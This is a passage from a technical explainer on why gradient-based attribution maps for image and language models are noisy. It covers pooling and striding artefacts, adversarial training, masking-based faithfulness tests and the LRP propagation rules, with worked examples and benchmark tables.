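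In the second experiment, the researchers separated the object from the background in 100 correctly classified images, then switched off the network's activations for one or the other in random order. Switching off object activations reduced the network's preference for the correct class much more. But when the researchers inspected the activations visually, the network seemed to retain background features about as often as object features. They left measuring this to future work.

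Kim and colleagues also traced the gradient backwards through Inception V4, a deep image classifier. Background regions had relatively small gradients in the upper layers and much larger ones near the input. They attribute this to repeated multiplication, which makes the noise grow exponentially. But the gradients on the object undergo the same multiplication, so it alone does not explain why the background gradients grow relative to them.

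This hypothesis mainly explains where unwanted relevance appears. It predicts scores on the background, but those scores could be steady from one image to the next, so explaining instability requires another mechanism as well. Kim and colleagues also caution that not all noise necessarily corresponds to irrelevant features.

### Max-pooling and striding

Muzellec and colleagues traced some of the scatter to the operations that shrink an image as it passes through a convolutional network. One is max-pooling, which sends the whole gradient to the largest activation in each small block. Suppose a block contains 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87, and so outputs 0.90. Multiplying gradient by activation gives the first position a score of 0.90, but setting that activation to zero lowers the output by only 0.01, because 0.89 becomes the largest. If the first activation drops by just 0.02, the whole score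 moves to the second position. Average pooling would give each position an equal share of the gradient.

The other operation is striding, in which a filter moves more than one pixel at a time. If a filter three pixels wide moves in steps of two, it covers every other pixel twice and the pixels between them once. With equal weights, the gradient alternates between 2 and 1 along the row. This pattern is an artefact in that it comes from the architecture and not from the picture, but it is accurate because the output is twice as sensitive to the pixels that the filter covers twice.

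If pooling and striding cause the scatter, it should also appear in untrained networks. Muzellec and colleagues found that the gradient's high-frequency content rose sharply at each max-pooling layer between the main blocks of a ResNet50, and that an untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend. Scatter that is present before training cannot represent anything the network has learned about images. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the effect, and results for VGG-16 were similar.

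Muzellec and colleagues then checked how much useful information the high frequencies carry. The gradient gives a linear prediction of how the output will change when the input changes slightly. Removing the high frequencies left this prediction nearly as accurate, while a gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient and random numbers all did much worse. They take this to mean that the high frequencies are noise. The test covers only small input changes, so it does not show whether the high frequencies matter when a pixel is masked completely.

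Pooling may also contribute to instability. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) shows that adding noise to a convolutional network's input can move parts of the attribution map to different positions. It separates each path's contribution to the gradient into constant weights and the derivatives of ReLU and max-pooling operations. Only these derivatives depend on the input, so a perturbation can alter the gradient only by changing which ReLUs are on or which activations max-pooling selects.

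The evidence for this cause comes mainly from convolutional networks. Filtering out high frequencies helped less on a vision transformer, and Muzellec and colleagues suggest that the noise there may have another cause.

### Whether the scattered pixels drive the decision

The apparent noise may actually be signal. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that pixels scattered across an image might be central to the network's decision, and they did not consider their evidence conclusive. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or results from the limits of the method.

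Mehrpanah and colleagues defend a version of this view, arguing that a noisy gradient reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information. Their main theorem connects two kinds of frequency, which are how quickly the network's output varies as pixel values change and how quickly the gradient varies across the image. For data such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels are similar, they show that higher frequencies in the output go with higher frequencies in the gradient. This would also explain why instability and scatter so often occur together. The proof relies on a linear approximation around a sharp change in the function and on a simplified theory of networks, and they advise caution about it.

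Some experimental evidence supports the idea that fine detail helps classification. When the softplus networks were trained for longer and without the limit on accuracy, the smoother ones had lower validation accuracy. However, ReLU networks also have better-tested starting weights, which could explain part of the gap.

However, a feature can have a large effect on the gradient and little influence on the decision, because taking a derivative multiplies each component of a function by its frequency. In $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the ripple contributes at most 0.01 to the output but up to 10 to the slope, compared with 1 from the straight line. The gradient accurately represents the function's dependence on the ripple, even though the ripple barely changes the output. Mehrpanah and colleagues can therefore be right that the scatter reflects a real property of the network, while Smilkov and colleagues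 are right that it is of little use for explaining the output. Deciding between them for a particular network requires a masking test.

### Cleaner gradients in adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training teaches a network to correctly classify training images altered by small perturbations chosen to mislead it. Networks trained this way tend to have much cleaner gradients that follow the visible object.

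Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on the shape of the data. Natural images occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel combinations. Around any image, some directions lead to other natural images and the rest lead away from them. Call the corresponding parts of the gradient $g_{\text{on}}$ and $g_{\text{off}}$. If small random noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the mean squared change in the output is $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$, and noise restricted to the directions that lead away from natural images produces $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. The ratio is

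$$\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

A network therefore responds little to unnatural changes if and only if its gradient points mostly along natural ones.

Ordinary training does not guarantee this, as an example with two pixels shows. Suppose the pixels have the same value in every training image, and the correct output is that value. A linear model with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fits the data perfectly, but so does one with weights of 50.5 and −49.5. If both pixels equal 1, the second model has gradient × input scores of 50.5 and −49.5. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 changes the second model's output by 1 and leaves the first model's output unchanged. Adversarial training would penalise the second model for this, but the ordinary training loss is the same for both.

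The large scores in this example reflect how sensitive the second model is, since setting its first pixel to zero would change the output by 50.5. They are therefore not gradient noise as defined above. So cleaner gradients after adversarial training may mean that training has removed a real but unwanted sensitivity, which fits the view that some scattered pixels do affect the output.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) reports a controlled comparison using BlockMNIST images, which combine a handwritten digit with an uninformative block containing a square patch. The gradient highlighted both blocks in ordinarily trained networks, but in adversarially trained ones it highlighted the digit and suppressed the patch. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradient in ordinary networks also suppressed the patch, which suggests that the relevance on the uninformative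 block is connected with having to recognise digits in either position.

The robust and ordinary networks in the BlockMNIST comparison included the same architectures, such as ResNet18, but their gradients were very different. Architecture alone therefore cannot explain the noise. ReLUs and downsampling may make noisy gradients likely, but the weights that training produces also matter. The robust network's clean gradient cannot serve as a corrected explanation of the ordinary network, which may classify the same image for different reasons. More robustness is also not always better. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, which affect both a network's accuracy and how closely its gradients match what people see.

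## What noisy relevance looks like in masking tests

A masking test replaces an input's features in order of their relevance scores and records how the output changes. If gradient noise dominates the scores, the order is close to arbitrary, and masking the top-ranked features changes the output about as much as masking the same number of features at random. But masking tests have their own weaknesses, and other faults in a map can produce the same result.

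### How the test works

The researcher starts with one input, one output (usually the logit of the predicted class) and a relevance map for that output. They use the map to rank the features from highest score to lowest, so features with large negative scores come last. They also choose a replacement value, such as zero, black or random noise.

In the MoRF ("most relevant first") version, the researcher replaces features one at a time, starting with the top-ranked one, and records the network's logit after each replacement until none of the original input is left. The LeRF ("least relevant first") version starts from the bottom of the same ranking. With a faithful map, the MoRF curve falls early, because the features that support the output disappear first, and the LeRF curve stays high for as long as possible.

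Achtibat and colleagues summarise each curve by its average height, which they call the area under the curve:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} f(x^{(k)}),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ replacements and $N$ is the number of recorded outputs. The final score is the area between the two curves,

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{MoRF}},$$

and a higher value means a more faithful map. Some researchers start from a fully masked input and restore the features one by one. Restoring the least relevant features first produces the same inputs as MoRF masking, only in reverse, so the area is the same.

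### A model with four features

Suppose a model adds up contributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from four features, and masking a feature removes its contribution. A perfect map ranks the features in that order. A poor map might put the feature that contributes 2 first, followed by those that contribute 4, 1 and 3.

| Ranking and curve | None masked | 1 masked | 2 masked | 3 masked | All masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
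| 4, 3, 2, 1: MoRF | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1: LeRF | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1: difference | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3: MoRF | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3: LeRF | 10 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3: difference | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The average difference is 2 for the perfect ranking and 0 for the poor one. Random rankings also average 0, because every order is as likely as its reverse, and reversing the order swaps the MoRF and LeRF curves.

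Relevance scores can satisfy conservation and still produce the poor ranking. If four features contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1, scores of 3.5, 0, 5 and 1.5 rank them in the wrong order but still sum to 10, the same total as the contributions.

Writing $c_p$ for the contribution of the feature in rank $p$, the area for this model is

$$\Delta A = \frac{3c_1 + c_2 - c_3 - 3c_4}{5}.$$

The formula uses only the order of the scores, not their values. Swapping the top two features of the perfect ranking lowers the area from 2 to 1.6, while swapping the top and bottom features lowers it to −1.6.

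How much noise does it take to ruin a test? Suppose an additive model has many features, the contributions follow a normal distribution, and each score equals the contribution plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise has $r$ times the standard deviation of the contributions, the expected area is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

of the area for a perfect map. This is 71% when the noise and the contributions vary equally, 32% when the noise varies three times as much, and 10% when it varies ten times as much. Moderate noise therefore costs little, and an area close to zero suggests either very strong noise or a different problem.

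### Symptoms of noise

The most direct sign of noisy relevance is that the two masking curves nearly coincide, so the area between them is close to that of a random ranking. Independent noise in an additive model can only move the expected area towards zero. An area well below zero needs another explanation, because the ranking then contains real information in the wrong order.

Neighbouring pixels with opposite signs are another symptom, and they can spoil a test even when the map highlights the right object. Suppose four object pixels contribute 1 each and four background pixels contribute nothing. A map gives two of the object pixels a score of 10, the other two −10, and the background pixels scores near zero. The absolute scores separate the object from the background, but the signed ranking puts half of the object at the top and half at the bottom. Both curves therefore run 4, 3, 2,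 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, and the area between them is zero.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found mixed signs of this kind with DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT. They built a network by hand, so they knew which pixels counted for and against each answer. DeepSHAP passed their test for locating the relevant pixels when they ignored the signs, but failed when they checked the positive and negative scores separately. On a trained VGG-16, it also gave opposite signs to nearby object pixels of similar colour. DeepSHAP differs from gradient × input, so mixed signs do not prove gradient noise.

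Noisy relevance can also make the ranking change when the input barely does. An ordinary masking test can miss this because it uses only one map per input. Suppose a model applies the earlier function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ to each of two pixels, with values 1 and 1.003, and adds the results. As before, gradient × input gives the two values scores of opposite sign. Swapping the values changes each pixel by only 0.003 but reverses the ranking. Because the two pixels matter almost equally, both rankings get nearly the same result in the masking test. To detect the instability, a researcher has to compute a second map for a slightly altered input and compare the rankings.

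### Masking patches instead of pixels

Researchers often rank patches of an image by their average score and mask them in that order. This takes fewer runs of the network, but it can hide noise. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging over a patch of 16 × 16 pixels divides its standard deviation by 16.

Suppose every object pixel contributes 1, every background pixel contributes 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A randomly chosen object pixel then outranks a randomly chosen background pixel only 53% of the time, while an object patch outranks a background patch 87% of the time. The patch test may therefore give a good result that is correct for patches but doesn't justify interpreting the relevance of individual pixels.

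Tests on text usually involve similar averaging. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and their co-workers added up the relevance across each token's embedding and masked the whole embedding at once. For images, they ranked and masked individual pixels, which is a stricter test of pixel-level noise.

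How a method groups pixels can also decide whether it passes. Zhang and colleagues tested LIME, which divides an image into segments and gives every pixel in a segment the same score. They measured agreement with the known answer on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME fell short of 0.5 with one segmentation algorithm, passed 0.5 but not 0.6 with another, and passed both thresholds with a third.

### Results on a vision transformer and a language model

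Achtibat and colleagues ran masking tests on ViT-B-16, a vision transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and on LLaMA 2-7b, a language model. For ViT-B-16, they used the same 3,200 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs for every method. For LLaMA 2, they used 4,000 samples in each of two tasks: judging whether IMDB film reviews were positive, and predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles from the first 512 tokens. For the review task, they trained a new final layer and kept the rest of the model fixed. In every test, they masked pixels or embeddings by setting them to zero, and they computed relevance for the logits.

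The comparison included two versions of LRP for transformers, CP-LRP and AttnLRP. A transformer's attention layers combine information from different positions using weights from a softmax function. AttnLRP passes relevance through the softmax, while CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and passes none through it.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
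| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The scores are areas between the LeRF and MoRF curves, so higher is better. Their standard errors are at most 0.03 for ImageNet, 0.05 for IMDB and 0.14 for Wikipedia. Scores are comparable only within a column, because logit scales differ between tasks. AttnLRP used the γ-rule in most linear layers of the vision transformer but the ε-rule throughout LLaMA 2.

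Gradient × input did better than random on ViT-B-16, but its score was about an eighth of AttnLRP's. On Wikipedia, its score was within the margin of error of random. KernelSHAP, which estimates contributions by masking many combinations of features and needs no gradients, scored 4.71 on ViT-B-16. The researchers did not run it on the language models because that would have taken too much computation.

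For ViT-B-16, masking from either end of the gradient × input ranking lowered the output faster than random masking. This effect is visible in the separate MoRF and LeRF curves but not in the area between them. Random rankings gave an average logit of 4.71 in both orders, while gradient × input gave 2.78 for MoRF and 3.69 for LeRF (these figures imply an area of about 0.9, slightly more than the 0.80 in the main results).

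This could not happen in an additive model. In such a model, the two average heights have the same sum for every ranking, because the features left after masking the top $k$ and those left after masking the rest together make up the whole input. In the four-feature example, the heights are 4 and 6 for the perfect ranking and 5 and 5 for the poor one. On ViT-B-16, they sum to 9.42 for random rankings but only 6.47 for gradient × input.

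One possible reason is that multiplying by the input puts pixels with values far from zero at both ends of the ranking. Replacing those pixels with zero changes the picture most, whichever end the test starts from. If the researchers had measured only the MoRF curve, gradient × input would have looked better than a method that combines attention weights with gradients, which had a MoRF average of 4.01. Measuring both curves reverses the result, since that method's area is 2.60.

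SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did no better than random on ViT-B-16 and much worse than random on Wikipedia. Restoring the tokens that SmoothGrad ranked highest first gave an average logit of 0.68, while restoring the lowest-ranked first gave 2.90. For random rankings, both averages were about 2.3. Independent noise would have brought the two averages closer together, so SmoothGrad must have made a systematic error. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers without using gradients, did even worse on Wikipedia, with a score of −3.49.

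### Why changing only the rule is informative

Replacing the ε-rule with the γ-rule raised the score of CP-LRP on ViT-B-16 from 2.53 to 6.06, with the network, images, replacement value and treatment of the softmax unchanged. The network therefore already contained the information needed for a much better ranking, but the ε-rule did not extract it. If unfamiliar masked images had been the main obstacle, they should have limited the γ-rule's score too.

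The gain from changing the rule suggests that the noise comes from how the linear layers divide relevance, particularly from cancellation, whose effects LRP-γ reduces and LRP-ε with a small ε does not. About three quarters of the gain came from the LeRF curve, whose average rose from 4.98 to 7.59, while the MoRF average fell from 2.45 to 1.53. The γ-rule thus mainly improved the bottom of the ranking, as expected if the ε-rule had been giving large negative scores to pixels that supported the answer.

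AttnLRP also improved on the same network, from 2.79 to 6.19. On two larger vision transformers, CP-LRP improved from 4.96 to 6.97 and from 4.07 to 5.99.

There are two reasons for caution. Achtibat and colleagues chose the γ-rule's settings by running masking tests on many combinations of rules. They settled on γ = 0.25 for convolutional layers and γ = 0.05 for most linear layers, and kept the ε-rule for the linear layers inside the attention modules. They then measured success with the same kind of test, which favours the γ-rule, although this alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gain. The γ-rule also changes the balance between positive and negative evidence, in addition to suppressing noise. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the ε-rule handles these linear layers badly, but weaker evidence that gradient shattering is the reason.

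### Masked inputs are unlike the training data

A photograph with a third of its pixels set to zero is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. The output might fall because the missing pixels were important, or because the network responds unpredictably to such an unusual image. In the second case, the test measures how well the network handles damaged images.

Zhang and colleagues used their hand-built network to measure how serious this problem can be. Its images contain coloured patches on a fixed-colour background. The network counts the pixels of each target colour and chooses the colour with the most. Since it counts every patch pixel equally, the correct relevance map is known. They set the weights by hand because training on artificial images does not guarantee that a network will use the intended features. In a separate experiment, a trained network classified every training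 image correctly but used only the objects near the edges, ignoring equally informative ones in the centre.

They built two versions of the counting network. One ignores unknown colours, while in the other, unknown colours activate extra channels with random connections to the counting layers, which imitates an unpredictable response to unfamiliar input. They then ranked several attribution methods by their agreement with the known answer and compared this ranking with the one from masking tests. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

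Adding the unpredictable response lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.47 for the test that removes pixels and from 0.42 to 0.02 for the test that restores them. For Sensitivity-N, which checks whether the summed scores of random groups of features match the change in output, it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Even without the unpredictable response, the agreement was far from perfect. A trained network may respond to masked images less erratically than this one, but the experiment shows that unfamiliar inputs can make a masking test almost useless for comparing methods.

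Measuring the area between the curves is a partial remedy. At each step, the LeRF and MoRF inputs have the same number of masked features. If the damage depends only on that number, it lowers both curves equally and cancels out in the difference. But the ViT-B-16 results show that the damage also depends on which pixels are masked, since gradient × input and random rankings had very different sums. Masking by a noisy map scatters the masked pixels across the image, while masking by a smoother map tends to cover solid areas. One pattern may be less like the images the network was trained on, and taking the difference between the curves does not necessarily remove this effect.

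Another remedy is to compare the map's top-ranked tokens with random ones. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) keep the 20% of tokens that a map ranks highest, remove the rest, and measure how much of the original prediction survives. They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The map's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats, so 50% is no better than chance. Because all the shortened texts are the same length, a high win rate can't come from shortening alone.

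Researchers tested attention and gradient maps for seven language models on four English datasets. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the map did worse than chance when they deleted the remaining tokens, and most of these were gradient maps. A few results were practically random, such as one at 49.6%, where chance is 50%. Others looked systematic, with gradient maps giving the highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence and ignoring words like "gorgeous" that expressed the reviewer's opinion.

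Comparing against random choices can change the result considerably. Basu and Chakraborty also compared their win rate with ERASER, an older benchmark that reports raw changes in the output, on 120 evaluations of reasoning steps written by large language models. The two measures disagreed in 53 cases, and in 49 of them ERASER gave a favourable result where the win rate did not. In one example, removing almost anything damaged the output, so the raw score was 0.86 out of 1 even though the chosen steps beat only 20% of random choices.

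Retraining tackles the problem more directly. F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, fine-tunes the network on masked inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But fine-tuning produces a different network, which may rely on different features, so a correct map of the original network could fail the test. Basu and Chakraborty similarly object that an audit should examine the network people actually use. They also note that fine-tuning takes hours for each dataset, while their own test takes minutes.

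### The replacement value changes the answer

Masking a feature means replacing it with another value, and no replacement is neutral. Suppose a model multiplies a pixel by −3, and the pixel is black, with a value of 0. Gradient × input gives the pixel a score of 0, and masking it with black leaves the output unchanged. Masking it with white, which has a value of 1, lowers the output by 3. The pixel's darkness supports the answer, but a test that masks with black cannot detect this.

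Small differences in the replacement value can matter too. In the counting network of Zhang and colleagues, the background is a very dark grey, with red, green and blue values of 20 out of 255. Integrated Gradients and occlusion (which masks one region at a time) both need a reference value for a missing pixel. Both passed the faithfulness test when this value was the background colour, but failed when it was black, the default in many applications.

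The effect is also large in language models. Basu and Chakraborty compared deleting tokens with replacing them with tokens from other examples. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the attention map for Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, while the gradient map had 83.7% and 83.4%. Attention therefore looked slightly better than the gradient with deletion but much worse with replacement.

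Neither masking method consistently gave higher scores. On long film reviews, Llama 3.2's attention map scored 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves very little coherent text. Switching methods moved five of the 28 attention comparisons across the 55% threshold that the researchers use for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap as a measure of uncertainty. This is a sensible minimum, although the two methods could still agree because they share a bias.

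### How much information the test keeps

The standard MoRF and LeRF tests mask the same number of features at each step, whichever map is used. Some newer tests for language models use the scores to decide how much to mask. They rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 and keep each token with a probability equal to its score, so a large part of the text stays unmasked if the average score is high.

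Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this makes comparisons unfair. For example, one map might score the words of a four-word text at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another might score them at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both maps rank the words identically, but the test keeps three words on average with the first and one with the second.

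This could favour noisy maps. If the noise is symmetric and the researcher rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, many tokens end up near 0.5. A cleaner map with one very important token and many irrelevant ones would have most scores near 0. Masking with the noisy map might then preserve the prediction better just because it keeps more of the text.

Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map so that

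$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $\pi$ is the fraction of the text to keep. In the four-word example, keeping two words on average requires $\alpha \approx 2.56$ for the map with high scores and $\alpha \approx 0.48$ for the map with low scores. The transformation preserves each map's ranking. The researchers repeat the test for different values of $\pi$, which also shows whether a map needs many tokens or only a few to preserve the prediction.

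Masking a token in a transformer also changes how the attention layers combine the remaining tokens. Huang and Chan therefore run their test both with attention weights recomputed for the masked text and with the weights kept from the original text. Keeping the original weights isolates the effect of losing the token's content. When they control for the amount of text, they find that no method is consistently best at selecting tokens sufficient for the prediction in Llama and Mistral models.

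### A bad score has several possible causes

Even a well-designed masking test cannot show by itself why a map failed. The map might contain gradient noise, or it might use a rule that mishandles part of the network. It might also measure sensitivity when the test measures the effect of removal, or assume a different replacement value from the one used in the test. Weight randomisation tests would not identify the cause either, because they check only whether a map changes when the network's weights do.

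Testing networks whose workings are known can rule out some of these explanations, because any mismatch must then come from the map or its settings. But the network that Zhang and colleagues built is less suitable for studying gradient noise. Each of its number detectors peaks sharply at the target value, where the slope changes from 1 to −1, so the gradient at a target pixel depends on the software's convention for the slope at a corner. Their experiments also cover only convolutional and fully connected networks, not transformers.

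Gradient × input did poorly on both models, but the main problem seems to lie in the linear layers of the vision transformer and in the non-linear operations of LLaMA 2. On ViT-B-16, switching CP-LRP from the ε-rule to the γ-rule raised its score by 3.53, while switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP, both with the γ-rule, raised it by only 0.13. On LLaMA 2 with Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 3.08 higher than CP-LRP, although both used the ε-rule in the linear layers.

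## Reducing noise by changing the propagation rule

LRP-γ and LRP-β reduce noise by limiting how much relevance a neuron can pass down when its positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, on the vision transformer ViT-B-16, switching from the ε-rule to the γ-rule improved CP-LRP's masking score from 2.53 to 6.06. But both rules have a setting that the user must choose, and a bad choice can add noise.

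### How the two rules limit cancellation

Let $P$ be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and $N$ the size of its negative ones, so that its total input is $P - N$ (ignoring the bias). LRP-0, LRP-γ and LRP-β all divide relevance within each group in proportion to the contributions. They differ only in how much each group gets. For each unit of relevance that the neuron holds, LRP-γ gives $1 + b$ to the positive group and $-b$ to the negative group, where

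$$b = \frac{N}{(1+\gamma)P - N}.$$

LRP-0 is the case γ = 0. LRP-β makes the same kind of split but sets $b = \beta$ for every neuron. LRP-γ is therefore LRP-β with a β that adapts to each neuron. The table gives the score of the negative input, per unit of relevance, for three neurons with two inputs each.

| Contributions | LRP-0 | LRP-γ, γ = 1 | LRP-β, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and −4.9 | −49 | −0.96 | −1 |
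| 5 and −1 | −0.25 | −0.11 | −1 |
| 5 and −0.01 | −0.002 | −0.001 | −1 |

Both rules prevent the very large score in the top row. In the bottom row, where the contributions barely cancel, LRP-γ stays close to LRP-0, but LRP-β gives a large negative score to an input that contributed very little.

For an active ReLU neuron without a bias, $N$ is smaller than $P$, so $b$ is below $1/\gamma$. The absolute values of the scores that the neuron passes down therefore add up to less than $1 + 2/\gamma$ times its own relevance. This limit, which LRP-0 lacks, is 41 for γ = 0.05, 9 for γ = 0.25, 3 for γ = 1 and 1.2 for γ = 10.

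The limit also explains why LRP-γ avoids the sudden jump that LRP-0 scores make when a ReLU switches off. As the neuron's relevance approaches zero, the scores it passes down must shrink too.

LRP-β has the same advantage at this boundary but creates a new jump elsewhere. If the neuron in the bottom row has a relevance of 4.99, β = 1 gives the weak input a score of −4.99. If that input's contribution then changed from −0.01 to 0.01, its score would jump to slightly above zero, even though the neuron's activation would change by only 0.02. The jump grows with β, which is one reason to expect high values to produce noisy maps. There is no jump with β = 0 because the rule then ignores negative contributions.

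### Why blurring the map is not equivalent

Blurring a gradient × input map would be a simpler way to get a smooth result. Blurring averages the scores of neighbouring pixels, whereas a propagation rule acts on the inputs to a neuron, which may come from opposite sides of the image. Achtibat and colleagues draw a similar general distinction between LRP and gradient methods: LRP breaks down each layer's function separately, while gradient × input replaces the whole network with one linear approximation.

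The two-layer example from the discussion of cancellation shows what blurring misses. Two pairs of pixels nearly cancel in two hidden neurons, which nearly cancel each other in the layer above. Suppose the first pair are neighbours on the object and the second pair are neighbours in the background.

| Method | Object pixels | Background pixels | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 250, −245 | −245, 240.1 | 980.1 |
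| LRP-0, then averaging each pair | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.45, −2.45 | 9.9 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1, in both layers | 0.384, −0.188 | −0.188, 0.092 | 0.85 |

All three maps add up to 0.1. Blurring removes the cancellation between neighbouring pixels but not the cancellation between the object and the background, which happened in the upper layer. A blur covering all four pixels would remove that too, but it would give each pixel 0.025, so the map would no longer distinguish the object from the background.

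Blurring can also give relevance to a pixel that had no effect, just because it lies next to one that did. LRP-γ gives a neuron's relevance only to inputs that contributed to it. In text, this difference matters even more, because averaging the scores of "not" and "good" would hide their opposite effects on the predicted sentiment of a film review.

This does not make the LRP-γ map correct. The two object pixels contributed 250 and −245 to their hidden neuron, a ratio of about −1, and the rule changed that ratio to about −2. Unlike blurring a map, which leaves the original scores available for inspection, changing the rule produces a different explanation from the start.

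### Different rules at different depths

The rooster map combined two rules in one network. Such a composite scheme assigns a rule to each layer or group of layers, and it takes no extra computation. A tutorial from TU Berlin shows this by writing LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ as special cases of one formula:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j \, \rho(w_{jk})}{\varepsilon + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} \, \rho(w_{j'k})} \, R_k.$$

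The function $\rho$ changes the weights before the division. LRP-0 and LRP-ε leave them as they are, while LRP-γ uses $\rho(w) = w + \gamma w^+$. The program needs only two helper functions, one for the weights and one for the term added to the denominator, and both can depend on the layer.

A common order for image classifiers is LRP-0 near the output, LRP-ε in the middle and LRP-γ near the input. One argument for using LRP-0 near the output is that gradient noise builds up with depth, so only a few layers' worth has accumulated there. Another is that negative evidence is especially informative there, because different classes use many of the same upper-layer neurons and differ mainly in the weights they attach to them. For example, if a neuron that detects feathers adds 4 to the score for "hen" and one that detects a large comb subtracts 2, LRP-0 gives them 4 and −2. LRP-β with β = 0 gives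 them 2 and 0, which hides that the comb counted against "hen".

In the middle layers, LRP-ε reduces the relevance that passes through weakly active neurons, where cancellation is most harmful. Near the input, negative contributions are often less interesting. For example, a filter that detects an edge might have a weight of 1 on one side and −1 on the other. With pixel values of 0.8 and 0.6, the contributions are 0.8 and −0.6, and LRP-0 gives the two pixels 4 and −3 per unit of relevance. Someone reading the map usually wants to know whether the edge mattered, not which side has the negative weight. LRP-γ with γ = 1 reduces the scores to 1.6 and −0.6, and larger values of γ reduce the negative score further.

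These arguments depend on what negative contributions mean at each depth. The size of the scores alone does not favour any order of rules. In the two-layer example above, using LRP-0 in one layer and LRP-γ with γ = 1 in the other makes the absolute scores sum to 28.9, whichever layer gets which rule. Growth factors multiply across layers, so one layer with strong cancellation can undo much of the improvement made in the others.

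Achtibat and colleagues chose γ for the vision transformer by layer type instead of depth, with a higher value for convolutional layers than for linear ones. ViT-B-16 has only one convolutional layer, which converts each patch of pixels into a list of numbers, so the strongest damping acts directly on the pixels.

A network with 16 layers and three possible rules for each has about 43 million composites, even with γ and ε fixed, so any search for a good one has to restrict the choices. Most schemes group the layers and search only over the settings for each group.

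### When γ is too low

The limit of $1 + 2/\gamma$ applies when the neuron's positive contributions outweigh its negative ones. Any active ReLU neuron without a bias meets this condition, and inactive ones carry no relevance. But many layers in modern networks don't feed directly into a ReLU. In ResNet-50, the last convolution in each block feeds an addition, and transformers contain many linear layers with no activation function after them. EfficientNetV2 and SwinV2 also use smooth activation functions that let small negative values through. In all these cases, a neuron can have a negative sum and still carry relevance.

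With a negative sum, LRP-γ can create a near-zero denominator that was not there before. Raising the positive contributions by a factor of $1 + \gamma$ may bring them level with the negative ones, and when $N = (1+\gamma)P$ the denominator is exactly zero. For example, a neuron with contributions of 1 and −10.9 has a sum of −9.9. Per unit of relevance, its inputs get these scores:

| Rule | Denominator | Input contributing 1 | Input contributing −10.9 |
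|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −9.9 | −0.10 | 1.10 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 10 | 0.1 | 110 | −109 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1000 | 990.1 | 1.01 | −0.01 |

LRP-0 is stable for this neuron, whereas γ = 10 makes the scores about a hundred times larger. A much higher γ moves the denominator away from zero again, but it does so by giving nearly all the relevance to the smaller input, which worked against the neuron's negative value. The resulting scores are stable, but it is hard to see why they would describe what this neuron did well.

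Binder and colleagues derive a condition that rules out such denominators. In the notation used here, it is

$$N < \sqrt{\gamma} \, P.$$

If this holds, the denominator is greater than $(1 + \gamma - \sqrt{\gamma})P$, and the positive group gets less than

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1+\gamma-\sqrt{\gamma}}$$

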